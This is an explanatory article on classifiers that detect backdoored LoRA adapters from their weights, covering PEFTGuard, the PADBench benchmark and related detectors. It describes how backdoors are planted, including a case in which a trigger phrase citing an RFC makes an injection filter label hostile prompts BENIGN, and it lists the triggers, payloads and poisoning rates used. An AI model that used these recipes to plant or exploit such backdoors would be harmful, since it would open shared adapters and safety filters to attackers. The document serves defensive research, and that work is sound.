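# Classifiers trained on LoRA adapter weights to detect backdoors

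## LoRA adapters, backdoors and classifiers that read weights

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small file of weight changes that gives an existing language model a new skill. People train adapters cheaply and share them on public sites. An adapter from a stranger can contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that an attacker chose and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to detect backdoored adapters from their weights, without running the model. They train a classifier on many adapters known to be benign or backdoored, then apply it to adapters whose status they do not know.

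### What an adapter contains

Most of the numbers in a language model sit in large matrices, a few in each of its layers. Take one of them, W, with d rows and k columns. It turns an input vector x into the output Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze W and train a correction beside it, so that the output becomes

h = Wx + (α/r) · BAx

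Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The adapter's rank, r, is much smaller than d or k. The LoRA update, ΔW = BA, has the same shape as W, so a user can add the scaled update to W once and then run the model at its original speed. The constant α sets the strength of the update, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter initially has no effect.

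A query matrix in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B and A together have 131,072 entries, which is 128 times fewer. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the file for one task from 350 GB to 35 MB. The low rank also restricts what the update can do, because the correction BAx is a mixture of the r columns of B for every input x.

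The trainer also chooses the target modules, the matrices that the adapter changes. A typical layer has seven: the query, key, value and output projections of the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, and three matrices in the feed-forward block that follows. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, but later adapters often change more. In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) took a census of 7,051 public adapters for seven widely used base models, the frozen models to which adapters attach. The median rank was 16, and only 2.1% of the adapters had a rank above 128. Three quarters changed all seven matrices, and fewer than a tenth changed only the query and value projections. A detector for public adapters therefore mostly has to handle updates to all seven matrices in a layer.

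Different pairs of B and A can give the same product, since BR and R⁻¹A multiply to BA for any invertible r × r matrix R. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that a classifier's output should not depend on which pair is in the file.

### How a backdoor gets into an adapter

A backdoor consists of a trigger, the input pattern that activates it, and a payload, the output that follows. Attackers usually install one by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the payload, so the model learns through ordinary training to produce the payload when it sees the trigger. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned in this way, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the trained model produces the payload.

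*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes an adapter that turns Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, into a security filter. The filter labels each user prompt INJECTION if it contains an attempt to smuggle hostile instructions into an application, and BENIGN otherwise. Lelle started with 546 labelled prompts and copied 25 of those marked INJECTION. He added the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a reference to an internet standard, to the start of each copy and changed its label to BENIGN. He then added the copies to the training set, where they made up about 4% of the examples.

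The resulting adapter labeled all 60 hostile test prompts BENIGN when the phrase preceded them. On unmodified prompts its accuracy was 95.7%, the same as that of an adapter trained without poisoned data, so testing it on ordinary prompts would not have revealed the backdoor.

With ten or fewer poisoned examples, the attack succeeded no more often than on the clean adapter. Lelle then trained three adapters at each count from 15 to 24, and the mean success rate rose from 31% to 94% over that range. So an adapter trained on poisoned data can have a weak backdoor, or none that works. Researchers usually label an adapter "backdoored" based on how they trained it, so some adapters with that label may not have a working backdoor.

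Sharing makes backdoored adapters a supply-chain problem, because one bad adapter can reach everyone who builds on it. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the size of an adapter for Llama-2-7B as about 10 MB, compared with 14 GB for the model itself. They imagine a medical question-answering adapter that performs well but also recommends a particular brand whenever a certain symptom comes up. People rarely adopt a whole language model from an unknown maker. Liu, Zhong and colleagues observed in *LoRATK* (2025), a later version of the same project, that people are more willing to try an unknown maker's adapter because doing so takes little effort.

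Hugging Face, the main public hub for models, held hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters when *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) appeared. In Kliukovkin's census, 1% of the adapters received 30% of a month's downloads, so a backdoor in a single popular adapter could do a lot of damage. Kliukovkin also reviewed 62 systems for running many adapters on one base model and found none that deals with admitting untrusted adapters.

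### What the defender has to work with

The defender is whoever must decide whether an adapter is safe to load, perhaps a hub operator or a single user. The defender has the adapter's weights and normally the base model, but not the training data, the trigger or the payload. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), the first detector built for adapters, also assumes that the defender does not know the training settings or the task. In practice, defenders usually know a little more, since the configuration file that comes with the weights gives the rank and most uploaders say what their adapter is for.

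In Lelle's account, the attacker controls the training data and the whole training procedure, and can test the adapter as often as necessary before publishing it. However, the attacker cannot alter the base model, which anyone can check against a published fingerprint, or the software the victim uses to run the model.

A defender could search the training data for poisoned examples, or screen each input as it reaches a running model. A defender who has neither the data nor a running model can only judge whether the adapter as a whole contains a backdoor, which Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, call model-level detection.

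Running an adapter to check for a backdoor is difficult because the tester has to find the trigger. Lelle's backdoor spread to phrases that were not in the training data, but only narrowly. Strongly backdoored adapters responded to references to other RFC documents 96% of the time, but to citations of the same form to other bodies' standards and catalogues, such as ISO or OWASP, only 17% of the time. A tester who guessed that the trigger was a technical citation but tried the wrong body would mostly have seen normal behaviour. Running thousands of adapters is also slow, which is the main objection to this approach in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026).

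Behavioural testing is still useful. Using test phrases that were not close to the trigger, Lelle caught 83 to 87% of the poisoned adapters in one collection and flagged no clean ones. The advantage of a weight-based detector is that it takes little compute and requires no guess about the trigger.

### Training a classifier on adapters

A meta-classifier is a classifier whose inputs are trained models or adapters. Suppose a hub wants to screen adapters for Llama-2-7B. Its staff first train a few hundred adapters on clean data and a few hundred on poisoned data, varying the task, the trigger and the seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run). They label each clean adapter 0 and each poisoned one 1.

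Next they turn each adapter into a fixed-length list of numbers, called its features. These might be all the entries of the updates ΔW or a few statistics computed from them. Then they fit an ordinary classifier to these features and the adapters' labels, adjusting its parameters until backdoored adapters tend to score near 1 and benign ones near 0. To check a stranger's adapter, they compute the same features, run the classifier on them, and flag the adapter if its score reaches a chosen threshold.

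Almost all the computation goes into training the classifier. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes meta-classifiers in general as computationally heavy to train but very fast to use afterwards.

The classifier is trained on two sets of adapters, one clean and one poisoned, and learns whatever separates them, whether or not that is the backdoor. If the poisoned adapters also differ in task, data or training settings, the classifier can rely on those differences instead. A stranger's adapter comes from neither set, so the method depends on real attackers leaving traces similar to those the defenders left when they attacked their own models.

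### Accuracy, false positives and AUC

Three metrics recur in the evidence. Detection accuracy is the share of adapters that a detector labels correctly at its chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of benign adapters that it flags as backdoored. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, and it does not depend on a threshold. An AUC of 1 means every backdoored adapter scores higher than every benign one, 0.5 is what guessing achieves, and 0 means every backdoored adapter scores lower.

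Accuracy and AUC can come apart completely. Take two benign adapters with scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and two backdoored ones with scores of 0.3 and 0.4. There are four ways to pair a backdoored adapter with a benign one, and the backdoored one scores higher in all four, so the AUC is 1.0. Now set the threshold at 0.5. The detector flags nothing. It is right about both benign adapters and wrong about both backdoored ones, for an accuracy of 50%. Other thresholds give other results from the same scores:

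| Threshold | Adapters flagged | Detection accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | both backdoored | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | both backdoored, one benign | 75% | 50% |

An AUC of 1.0 thus means that some threshold separates the two groups in that test. It does not identify that threshold, and a defender with unlabelled adapters has to set one in advance. To compute accuracy, *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026), a recent weight-based detector, flags the n highest-scoring adapters in the test set, where n is the true number of backdoored ones. In the example above, that rule would flag the top two and report 100%. Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy computed this way measures how well the scores separate the two groups and does not estimate accuracy in use.

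Pitzalis and colleagues trained their detector on several adapter methods and tested it on one it had not seen, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training. The AUC was 0.26, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. In about three out of four pairs of one benign and one backdoored adapter, the benign adapter had the higher score. Reversing the scores would have given an AUC of 0.74, but only someone who already had labelled AdaLoRA adapters would know to reverse them.

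### From queries to weights

The best-known early meta-classifier for backdoors, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), used models' outputs rather than their weights ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor). Xu and colleagues presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021. For each task, they trained 2,048 benign and 2,048 backdoored models, fed every model the same ten inputs, and joined each model's outputs into one vector. A small neural network then used that vector to classify the model as benign or backdoored.

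The ten inputs began as random noise. Because every step from the input to the classifier's output is differentiable, Xu and colleagues could use gradient descent to tune the inputs and the classifier together until the responses of the two groups differed as much as possible. To prepare for unknown attacks, they randomized the trigger's shape, position and content, the payload, and the poisoning rate for each backdoored model.

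The average AUC was over 97% across tasks that included images, speech, electricity readings and film reviews. A variant that trained only on benign models and flagged anything unusual did no better than guessing in two of nine tests. Much of the detector's accuracy evidently came from training on examples of backdoored models.

The approach worked less well on language models that generate text. Sun and colleagues found that MNTD correctly labelled 88% of adapters for RoBERTa, an older model, when the task was to sort film reviews into positive and negative. On Llama-2-7B adapters trained to follow instructions, it labelled 51% correctly, which is no better than guessing. Generated text varies with context in a way that a fixed set of class scores does not, so a few tuned queries may be less informative.

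Other groups had meanwhile trained classifiers on the weights themselves. *MLDS* (2021), a dataset for studying networks through their parameters, included normal and backdoored versions of five families of networks. Simple classifiers trained on 800 networks of each kind told them apart with high accuracy in four families and failed in the fifth. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on the parameters of about 4,000 clean and backdoored image classifiers. It was right more than 99% of the time when the test triggers came from the same distribution as the training triggers, but they reported only "some success" on other backdoors. Larger experiments with adapters show the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

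Adapters are in some ways easier for a classifier to read than whole networks. Reordering the neurons inside a layer rearranges a network's weights without changing the function it computes, so two equivalent networks trained from scratch may have little in common entry by entry. Putterman and colleagues point out that adapters for one base model generally can't be reordered this way, because the frozen matrices fix what each row and column of ΔW means. Different pairs of B and A can still give the same ΔW, but multiplying B by A removes this ambiguity. An adapter also isolates what fine-tuning changed, whereas finding those changes in a fully fine-tuned model requires subtracting the original weights.

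In 2024, Putterman and colleagues proposed treating LoRA weights as a type of data, and listed detecting harmful fine-tunes as one possible use. Detectors for backdoored adapters soon followed. PEFTGuard multiplies each adapter's low-rank matrices together and passes the resulting weight updates to a neural network, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduce each adapter to twenty statistics and fit a much simpler classifier.

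## How PEFTGuard classifies an adapter

PEFTGuard gives a neural network almost all the information in an adapter, and the network learns during training what distinguishes backdoored adapters from clean ones. Sun and colleagues posted the method in November 2024 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. It follows the usual steps for a meta-classifier, using as features the entries of an adapter's weight updates, arranged in a large array of fixed shape. PEFTGuard needs the weights, so it cannot check a model available only through an online interface.

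An adapter contains everything that fine-tuning added, so a backdoor should leave some trace in it. Sun and colleagues looked for one in adapters for RoBERTa-base, a small 12-layer model. They plotted the query updates from each layer with t-SNE, which draws complicated items as points on a plane and places similar ones close together. In every layer, the benign and backdoored adapters separated to some extent. t-SNE does not use labels, so the two groups evidently differed enough to show up without a trained classifier, though the plots don't show what caused the difference.

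### Making the labelled adapters

For each experiment, Sun and colleagues choose a base model, a dataset and an attack. They draw random subsets of the dataset and train one adapter on each, so the benign adapters also differ from one another. To make the backdoored adapters, they poison 5% of the training examples.

One of the collections in PEFTGuard uses AG News, a set of news items that the model must sort into World, Sports, Business and Tech. In the InsertSent attack, the trigger is the sentence "I watched this 3D movie with my friends last Friday", inserted at a random place in the news item, and the payload is the answer "World". The collection contains 250 benign and 250 backdoored adapters for Llama-2-7B. Four fifths of such a collection go into training and one fifth into the test. A tenth of the training portion is set aside to monitor the classifier's progress, which leaves 360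 adapters to learn from, 40 for monitoring and 100 for the test.

This stage takes a lot of work, because every labelled example is itself a fine-tuned adapter. In a note printed with Sun and colleagues' paper, the conference's reviewers listed this work among their concerns. Sun and colleagues reply that a new setting may need fewer adapters, since their classifier reached 97% accuracy on one collection after training on just 100.

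### From an adapter to a tensor

The shapes of B and A depend on the rank, so a network built for the matrices of a rank-8 adapter could not accept those of a rank-256 adapter. PEFTGuard avoids this problem by multiplying each B by its A, which gives a matrix of the same shape whatever the rank.

In their main experiments, the adapters change the query and value projections. For layer l, Sun and colleagues place the two updates one behind the other, like two sheets of paper:

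D⁽ˡ⁾ = [ΔW_q⁽ˡ⁾, ΔW_v⁽ˡ⁾], with shape 2 × d × k

They then stack the pairs from all L layers in order:

F = D⁽¹⁾ ‖ D⁽²⁾ ‖ … ‖ D⁽ᴸ⁾, with shape 2L × d × k

The result is a tensor, which here just means a three-dimensional array. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and its query and value matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, so the tensor is 64 × 4,096 × 4,096. It has 1,073,741,824 entries, or about 1.07 billion. The adapter file has far fewer. Each of the 64 updates takes r × (4,096 + 4,096) stored numbers, which gives these totals:

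| Rank | Numbers stored in B and A | Numbers in the tensor | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.2 million | 1.07 billion | 256-fold |
| 16 | 8.4 million | 1.07 billion | 128-fold |
| 256 | 134 million | 1.07 billion | 8-fold |
| 2,048 | 1.07 billion | 1.07 billion | none |

Multiplying B and A gives the defender a common format, and equivalent pairs of B and A produce the same tensor. The multiplication adds no information, because every entry of the tensor is computed from B and A.

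The tensor can still differ between adapters that have the same effect on the model. The model scales BA by α/r, but Sun and colleagues define the update as BA alone. The missing factor makes no difference to the classifier if every adapter in a collection has the same α and rank, but public adapters vary in both. An adapter trained with a large α can achieve the same effect with a smaller BA than one trained with a small α, so its tensor would have smaller entries.

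Variants of LoRA need slightly different handling. AdaLoRA stores each update as three matrices, whose product is an array of the usual shape. DoRA trains a low-rank update and a vector of magnitudes that rescales the columns of the resulting matrix. Sun and colleagues also define the update as BA for DoRA, which omits the magnitudes, so a tensor built from that definition contains only part of what DoRA changed.

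### What fixes the shape

The tensor's shape no longer depends on rank, but it still depends on the base model and the target modules. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers with 768 × 768 attention matrices, so its tensor is 24 × 768 × 768, or about 14 million numbers. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers with 5,120 × 5,120 matrices, so its tensor has about 2.1 billion. A network built for one shape can't process another, so Sun and colleagues train a new classifier whenever the input dimensions change. They also report shrinking tensors from different base models to a common size and still detecting backdoors well, but they give no figures and leave open whether such a classifier would work on a base model absent from its training.

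The number of sheets depends on the target modules. An adapter for Llama-2-7B that changes only the query projection has 32, and one that changes the query, key, value and output projections has 128. The stacking formula assumes that all the updates have the same shape. This is true of the four attention projections in Llama-2-7B, but in Llama-3-8B several query heads share each value head, so the value matrix has 1,024 rows while the query matrix has 4,096. Their updates can't be stacked without a further step, such as padding the smaller one. Sun and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and write that they designed different network structures for different model architectures.

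The three feed-forward matrices raise the same problem even in Llama-2-7B, because one of their dimensions is 11,008 instead of 4,096. Most of the public adapters in Kliukovkin's census change these matrices too. A defender could pass only the query and value updates from such an adapter to PEFTGuard, but the classifier would then have no information about the other five matrices.

### The network

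The tensor is too large for a fully connected layer. Every neuron in such a layer has a separate weight for every input, so a single neuron would need 1.07 billion weights. A layer of 100 neurons would need about 107 billion, more than fifteen times as many as Llama-2-7B has. PEFTGuard therefore starts with a convolutional layer, which shrinks the input before the fully connected layers process it.

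A convolutional layer consists of small filters that slide over the input. Each filter has one set of weights, which it applies at every position. For a filter with weights w and bias b that moves s entries at a time, the output at position (u, v) is

z(u, v) = b + Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j w(c, i, j) · F(c, su + i, sv + j)

The sum over c covers all 64 sheets, while i and j cover a small window of rows and columns. Each output number therefore combines patches from the same position in every query and value update matrix in the model.

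Suppose the window is 8 by 8 and moves eight entries at a time. The filter then has 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 weights and produces a 512 by 512 grid, or about 262,000 numbers instead of 1.07 billion. With 16 filters there would be about 4.2 million numbers, which a fully connected layer can handle. The fully connected layers then combine the outputs from all positions into a score, and PEFTGuard labels the adapter 1 for backdoored or 0 for benign.

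Convolution suits images because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and an edge looks much the same anywhere. Weight matrices have less of this structure. Each column of a query or value update corresponds to one coordinate of the layer's input, and the order of those coordinates is arbitrary. Rows are somewhat more ordered, because those belonging to one attention head are grouped together. Reusing a filter across the whole matrix therefore mainly reduces the number of weights the classifier has to learn. Since each position has the same meaning in every adapter for one base model, the fully connected layers can learn which positions matter.

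### Training the classifier

Sun and colleagues train the network with Adam, a standard method that adjusts each weight's step size during training. The initial learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, is 2 × 10⁻⁵. A weight decay of 10⁻⁵ pulls the weights slightly towards zero to discourage overfitting. The network processes a batch of four adapters between weight updates, so one pass through 360 training adapters takes 90 updates.

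The small batch makes sense because one Llama-2-7B tensor occupies 4 GiB at four bytes per number, so a batch of four takes up 16 GiB before the network computes anything. Memory was also a constraint when Pitzalis and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on 850 adapters to compare it with their own detector. The tensors would have taken about 3.3 TiB of memory, but their machines had about 120 GiB, so they loaded each adapter only when it was needed. In 24 hours they completed almost three passes through the data, or roughly one adapter every 35 seconds. Much of that time was spent on loading, which better hardware would speed up. Their PEFTGuard results in that comparison therefore come from a short training run.

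A detector can use the product BA without ever building it. Pitzalis and colleagues work with the singular values of each update, which measure how strongly it amplifies inputs along its main directions. They factor the thin matrices as B = Q_b R_b and Aᵀ = Q_a R_a, where the columns of each Q have unit length and are perpendicular to one another. The update then becomes

BA = Q_b (R_b R_aᵀ) Q_aᵀ

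Multiplying by Q_b and Q_aᵀ does not change the nonzero singular values, so they can be computed from the small matrix R_b R_aᵀ. For a whole query update at rank 256, this matrix has 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in ΔW. The singular-value features for all 850 adapters fit in 164 MiB. However, singular values do not show which rows and columns an update changes. PEFTGuard keeps that information in the tensor, and its network can use it if it helps.

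Sun and colleagues train the classifier three times for each experiment and report the average. The spread between runs measures how much the result depends on chance in training the classifier, but not how much it would change with a newly trained collection of adapters.

### Tests of other architectures

To find out how much the design of the network matters, Sun and colleagues replaced parts of it and repeated the detection test on AG News adapters for Llama-2-7B. Their accuracy and AUC for the original design match those they report for the InsertSent attack, so the tests presumably used the 500 adapters described above. With 100 test adapters and three runs, each design then made 300 verdicts, and the reported percentages translate into whole numbers of errors:

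| Design | Detection accuracy | AUC | Errors in 300 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: one convolutional layer, then fully connected layers | 98.33% | 0.996 | 5 |
| Deeper network with residual layers | 98.00% | 0.986 | 6 |
| Deeper network with more convolutional layers | 96.33% | 0.973 | 11 |
| Max pooling in place of convolution | 89.33% | 0.903 | 32 |
| Average pooling in place of convolution | 50.00% | 0.742 | 150 |

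The deeper convolutional network has extra convolutional layers, adaptive pooling layers (which shrink their input to a fixed size) and fewer fully connected layers. The residual version replaces the intermediate convolutions with residual layers, which add their input to their output to make deep networks easier to train. Sun and colleagues conclude from the similar results that their original design is a suitable choice. The difference between five and six errors is too small to rank the original above the residual version. A defender can apparently change the network substantially without losing much accuracy, at least on adapters made by the same recipe.

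The pooling results vary much more. A pooling layer divides each sheet into blocks and reduces each block to one number, which is the largest entry in max pooling and the mean in average pooling. Neither type has weights to learn, and both process the 64 sheets separately, whereas a convolutional filter combines them.

### What the failure of average pooling can show

Averaging removes most of the information in an update because positive and negative entries cancel. For example, a block containing 3, −3, 3 and −3 has a mean of 0, the same as a block of four zeros. Max pooling can tell the two blocks apart because their maxima are 3 and 0. A convolutional filter with weights 1, −1, 1 and −1 can too, because it outputs 12 for the first block and 0 for the second.

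In a large block, the cancellation is severe. If the entries behave like random numbers centred on zero, the mean of n entries is typically √n times smaller than a single entry, or 128 times smaller for a 128 by 128 block. The structure of a LoRA update does not prevent this, because averaging BA over a block is the same as averaging the corresponding rows of B and columns of A and then multiplying the averages. Any pattern that cancels within either matrix therefore disappears.

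Block averages therefore seem to be a poor summary of these updates, and the difference between benign and backdoored adapters is probably not mainly a shift of all the entries in one direction. Averaging did not remove the signal entirely, since the AUC was still 0.742. The accuracy was exactly 50% in all three runs, on a test set that was half benign and half backdoored. Most likely all the scores fell on one side of the classifier's threshold, so it gave every adapter the same label.

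Poor training could produce that outcome even when the inputs contain useful information. Pooled values are very small, so changes in the network's weights have less effect on its output. With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the network may still have given nearly the same output for every adapter after training. Rescaling the pooled values or training for longer might have raised the accuracy. A different threshold would certainly have raised it if the scores ranked the adapters as well as the AUC suggests.

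The result also doesn't show which layers, projections or entries carry the signal. Replacing the convolution removes both the learned weights and the mixing of sheets, and may change the number of values that reach the fully connected layers. Any of these changes could account for part of the drop. Max pooling does better, which suggests that large entries carry some of the signal, but that could mean a few unusual entries or slightly larger updates everywhere. Shuffling the entries within each matrix before training would help separate these possibilities, because it changes the entries' positions but not their sizes.

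Other evidence suggests that the signal is spread out. In the RoBERTa plots, all 12 layers showed some separation between benign and backdoored adapters. Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers for Llama-2-7B adapters that changed only the query, only the key or only the value projection, and none of these classifiers made an error. Pitzalis and colleagues trained their own detector on the same adapter library and found that its inputs contributed fairly evenly to its scores across layers, attention heads and projections. Their detector uses singular values instead of raw entries, so PEFTGuard's network could still rely on a more localized signal.

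## PADBench and accuracy on held-out adapters

The AG News adapters described above come from PADBench, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues released with PEFTGuard. They list 13,300 adapters, 5,900 benign and 7,400 backdoored, in 36 combinations of base model, dataset, attack and adapter settings. Pitzalis and colleagues, who reused the benchmark in 2026, call it the largest library of backdoored adapters. Much of the evidence for PEFTGuard comes from tests on held-out PADBench adapters, which were made with the same recipe as the classifier's training adapters but were not used in training.

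### Datasets, triggers and payloads

The text adapters were trained on five datasets. Three are for specific tasks, and the other two are for general instruction following. The creators of those two datasets had already added the poisoned examples.

| Dataset | Task | Trigger | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Label a film review positive or negative | Four different attacks | "positive" |
| AG News | Sort a news item into one of four topics | Four different attacks | "World" |
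| SQuAD | Answer a question | The phrase "no cross, no crown" | "idiot" |
| toxic-backdoors-alpaca | Follow instructions | The word "SolidGoldMagikarp" | Toxic text |
| toxic-backdoors-hard | Follow instructions | A sentence containing "Manchester United" | Toxic text |

Models usually classify IMDB and AG News texts by scoring each class, but Sun and colleagues had the language models write the label as text.

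The four attacks on IMDB and AG News all come from earlier research:

- RIPPLES inserts a rare string of letters from a list of five, such as "cf" or "mn".
- InsertSent inserts the fixed sentence about a 3D movie.
- Syntactic paraphrases the text into one sentence structure, with a subordinate clause and a comma before the subject and verb.
- StyleBkd has a language model rewrite the text in a biblical style.

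Searching the training data for repeated strings might expose RIPPLES or InsertSent, but Syntactic and StyleBkd leave no such string because their trigger is the form of the text, and the words can vary.

On the three task datasets, the backdoors in Llama-2-7B adapters work reliably, with average attack success rates between 92.7% and 99.8%. They also do no visible harm to normal performance. Benign AG News adapters classify 94.0% of ordinary news items correctly, and backdoored ones between 93.8% and 94.3%, depending on the attack. (In some of the toxic collections the payload appears much less often.)

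### Adapter methods, base models and ranks

PADBench covers five ways of training a low-rank adapter: LoRA, AdaLoRA, DoRA, QLoRA and LoRA+. QLoRA compresses the frozen base model to four bits per weight to save memory during training, and LoRA+ gives the B matrix a higher learning rate than the A matrix.

The seven language models are Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, ChatGLM-6B-v2, Flan-T5-XL and RoBERTa-base. Sun and colleagues added two models that process images. For ViT-base, an image classifier, the trigger is a 5-by-5-pixel white square in the bottom right corner. Qwen2-VL-2B answers questions about pictures, and with a backdoored adapter, it replies "BOMB" when the question contains "no cross, no crown".

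Llama-2-7B accounts for 9,300 of PADBench's 13,300 adapters and is the only base model with more than one dataset or attack. Each of the other eight base models has a single collection of 500 adapters, so a good result on Llama-3-8B, for example, covers only one trigger and one dataset.

PADBench adapters also differ from those that people share publicly. About three quarters have a rank above 128, most often 256, but very few public adapters in Kliukovkin's census do. Most PADBench adapters change the query and value projections, and none in the inventory changes the feed-forward matrices, which most public adapters change. A high rank lets the attacker's training change the weights in more ways, and it's hard to say in advance whether that makes a backdoor easier or harder to find. Pitzalis and colleagues caution that PADBench cannot capture the full variety of adapters in circulation.

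### How the split works

Most collections have the same size and split as the AG News collection described earlier, with 100 of the 500 adapters held out for testing. Eight smaller collections, each with 50 benign and 50 backdoored adapters, cover other ranks and are used to test transfer.

IMDB and AG News each have one benign set, which Sun and colleagues reuse for all four attacks. The total of 13,300 counts these shared adapters once. Counting them once for each attack would give 14,800.

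The sharing saves a lot of training, but the four results for a dataset are therefore not independent. If the benign AG News adapters differed from the backdoored ones in some way unrelated to backdoors, such as how or when they were trained, all four classifiers could use that difference, which would raise all four scores.

### Held-out accuracy

In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues kept the base model (Llama-2-7B) and adapter method (LoRA) fixed and varied the dataset and attack. The last column again shows the average accuracies as errors across three classifier runs.

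| Dataset | Attack | Detection accuracy | AUC | Errors in 300 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | InsertSent | 100.00% | 1.000 | 0 |
| toxic-backdoors-alpaca | Word | 100.00% | 1.000 | 0 |
| toxic-backdoors-hard | Sentence | 100.00% | 1.000 | 0 |
| AG News | InsertSent | 98.33% | 0.996 | 5 |
| AG News | RIPPLES | 100.00% | 1.000 | 0 |
| AG News | Syntactic | 99.33% | 0.998 | 2 |
| AG News | StyleBkd | 100.00% | 1.000 | 0 |
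| IMDB | InsertSent | 99.33% | 0.997 | 2 |
| IMDB | RIPPLES | 100.00% | 1.000 | 0 |
| IMDB | Syntactic | 99.00% | 0.984 | 3 |
| IMDB | StyleBkd | 99.67% | 1.000 | 1 |

That is 13 errors in 3,300 verdicts, though the three runs label the same adapters, so there are far fewer than 3,300 independent trials.

Some of the errors probably come from a single unusual adapter. On IMDB with the Syntactic attack, the test set had 50 benign and 50 backdoored adapters, and accuracy was exactly 99% in every run, so the classifier misclassified one adapter each time. The AUC of 0.984 means that about 40 of the 2,500 pairs of one benign and one backdoored adapter were ranked in the wrong order. One adapter that scored on the wrong side of 40 of the 50 in the other group would produce both numbers.

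Sun and colleagues then varied the adapter method, using Llama-2-7B and toxic-backdoors-hard. Accuracy was 100% for LoRA, LoRA+ and AdaLoRA, 99.67% for QLoRA and 98.00% for DoRA, and the AUC was 1.000 for all five. The reported spread for DoRA was 2.65 percentage points. With 100 test adapters, that average and spread mean the three DoRA runs must have scored 95%, 99% and 100%. In the weakest run, the classifier ranked the adapters almost perfectly but misclassified five of them because its threshold was in the wrong place. The runs differed only in the random choices made in training the classifier, so the threshold's position depends partly on chance, even with familiar adapters.

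Results were just as high across base models:

| Base model | Detection accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.00% | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.00% | 1.000 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 100.00% | 1.000 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 100.00% | 1.000 |
| Llama-2-13B | 99.67% | 1.000 |
| ChatGLM-6B-v2 | 99.33% | 1.000 |
| RoBERTa-base | 98.33% | 1.000 |

Sun and colleagues write that all seven tests used toxic-backdoors-hard, but their inventory lists IMDB for RoBERTa. IMDB is more plausible because RoBERTa is not designed to generate text. Accuracy on the two image-processing models was 99.67% for ViT-base and 99.33% for Qwen2-VL-2B.

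Each row in this table has its own classifier. The table therefore shows that the procedure for building a detector worked on seven models with quite different architectures, but not that a single detector can handle all seven.

### What a held-out test of this design establishes

In the InsertSent collection for AG News, all 250 backdoored adapters learned the same trigger sentence and the same payload, on the same base model, at the same rank and poisoning rate. The test adapters differ from the training adapters in which news items they learned from and in the randomness of their training runs, but they match in everything a real attacker would choose.

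A classifier could pass this test by learning the pattern that training on one particular trigger sentence leaves in the weights of Llama-2-7B adapters. To build such a classifier, the defender has to know the trigger, and could then simply insert it into a few sports reports and see whether the model answers "World". The held-out tests therefore don't match the situation that Sun and colleagues set out to address, in which the defender knows neither the trigger nor the training settings. Their transfer tests come closer.

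The trigger stays the same throughout a PADBench collection, except for the five strings of letters in RIPPLES and the varying sentences around "Manchester United". Earlier detectors were tested on more varied held-out models. Xu and colleagues varied the attack from model to model. For *T-Miner*, a detector for text classifiers, Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021) trained 40 backdoored models per attack, each with a different trigger phrase.

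The held-out results still show that poisoning one training example in twenty changes an adapter's weights in a way that recurs across random subsets of the data, and that a classifier can learn this change from a few hundred adapters. The classifier is not just memorizing individual adapters, because it has never seen the ones it labels. It could have failed, since poisoned and clean adapters perform equally well on ordinary inputs, and the variation between random subsets might have hidden the difference between them.

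A much simpler classifier than PEFTGuard's network can also separate backdoored adapters from clean ones. Pitzalis and colleagues trained one logistic regression on singular-value statistics pooled from 23 PADBench configurations for Llama-2-7B. On held-out adapters from those configurations, it reached an AUC of 0.9986 and an accuracy of 97.9%, with the classification threshold set from the true number of backdoored test adapters. Of the eleven collections in the first table, AG News with InsertSent gave the lowest accuracy for both detectors, and neither misclassified any of the rank-256 LoRA adapters from the two toxic datasets. Since two such different methods did well on the same collections, the backdoored and clean adapters in those collections are probably very easy to tell apart.

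Held-out tests can't settle whether that difference comes from the backdoor itself.

### Accuracy with fewer training adapters

Sun and colleagues also checked how many training adapters the classifier needs. They used the Llama-2-7B adapters for toxic-backdoors-hard, left the test set unchanged, and trained on balanced samples of 100 to 360 adapters. With 100 training adapters, accuracy was 97% and the AUC was 0.995. With 200 or more, accuracy was 100%.

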